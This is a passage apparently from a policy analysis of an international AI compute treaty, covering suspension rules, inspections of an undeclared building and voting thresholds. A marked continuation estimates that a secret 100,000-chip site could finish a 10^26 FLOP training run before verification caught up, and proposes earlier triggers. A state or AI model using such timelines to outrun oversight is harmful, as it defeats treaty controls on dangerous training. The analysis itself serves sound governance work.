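If China's suspension simply expired after 60 days, on 14 May, America's allies could help the United States by prolonging the talks until China was bound again. The suspension should instead continue until the United States has admitted inspectors and they have accounted for the building. Ending the whole agreement could require three-quarters of the other parties, including China, to vote for it, so that neither a single US ally nor a group of smaller states could decide the outcome alone.

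None of this would work against a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents that started on the same day. It would complete 10²⁶ FLOP by about 2 March, before the United States had to explain the building. To have a chance of stopping such a run, the parties would need to open the review earlier, when chips went missing from the register or satellite images first showed an undeclared data centre under construction.
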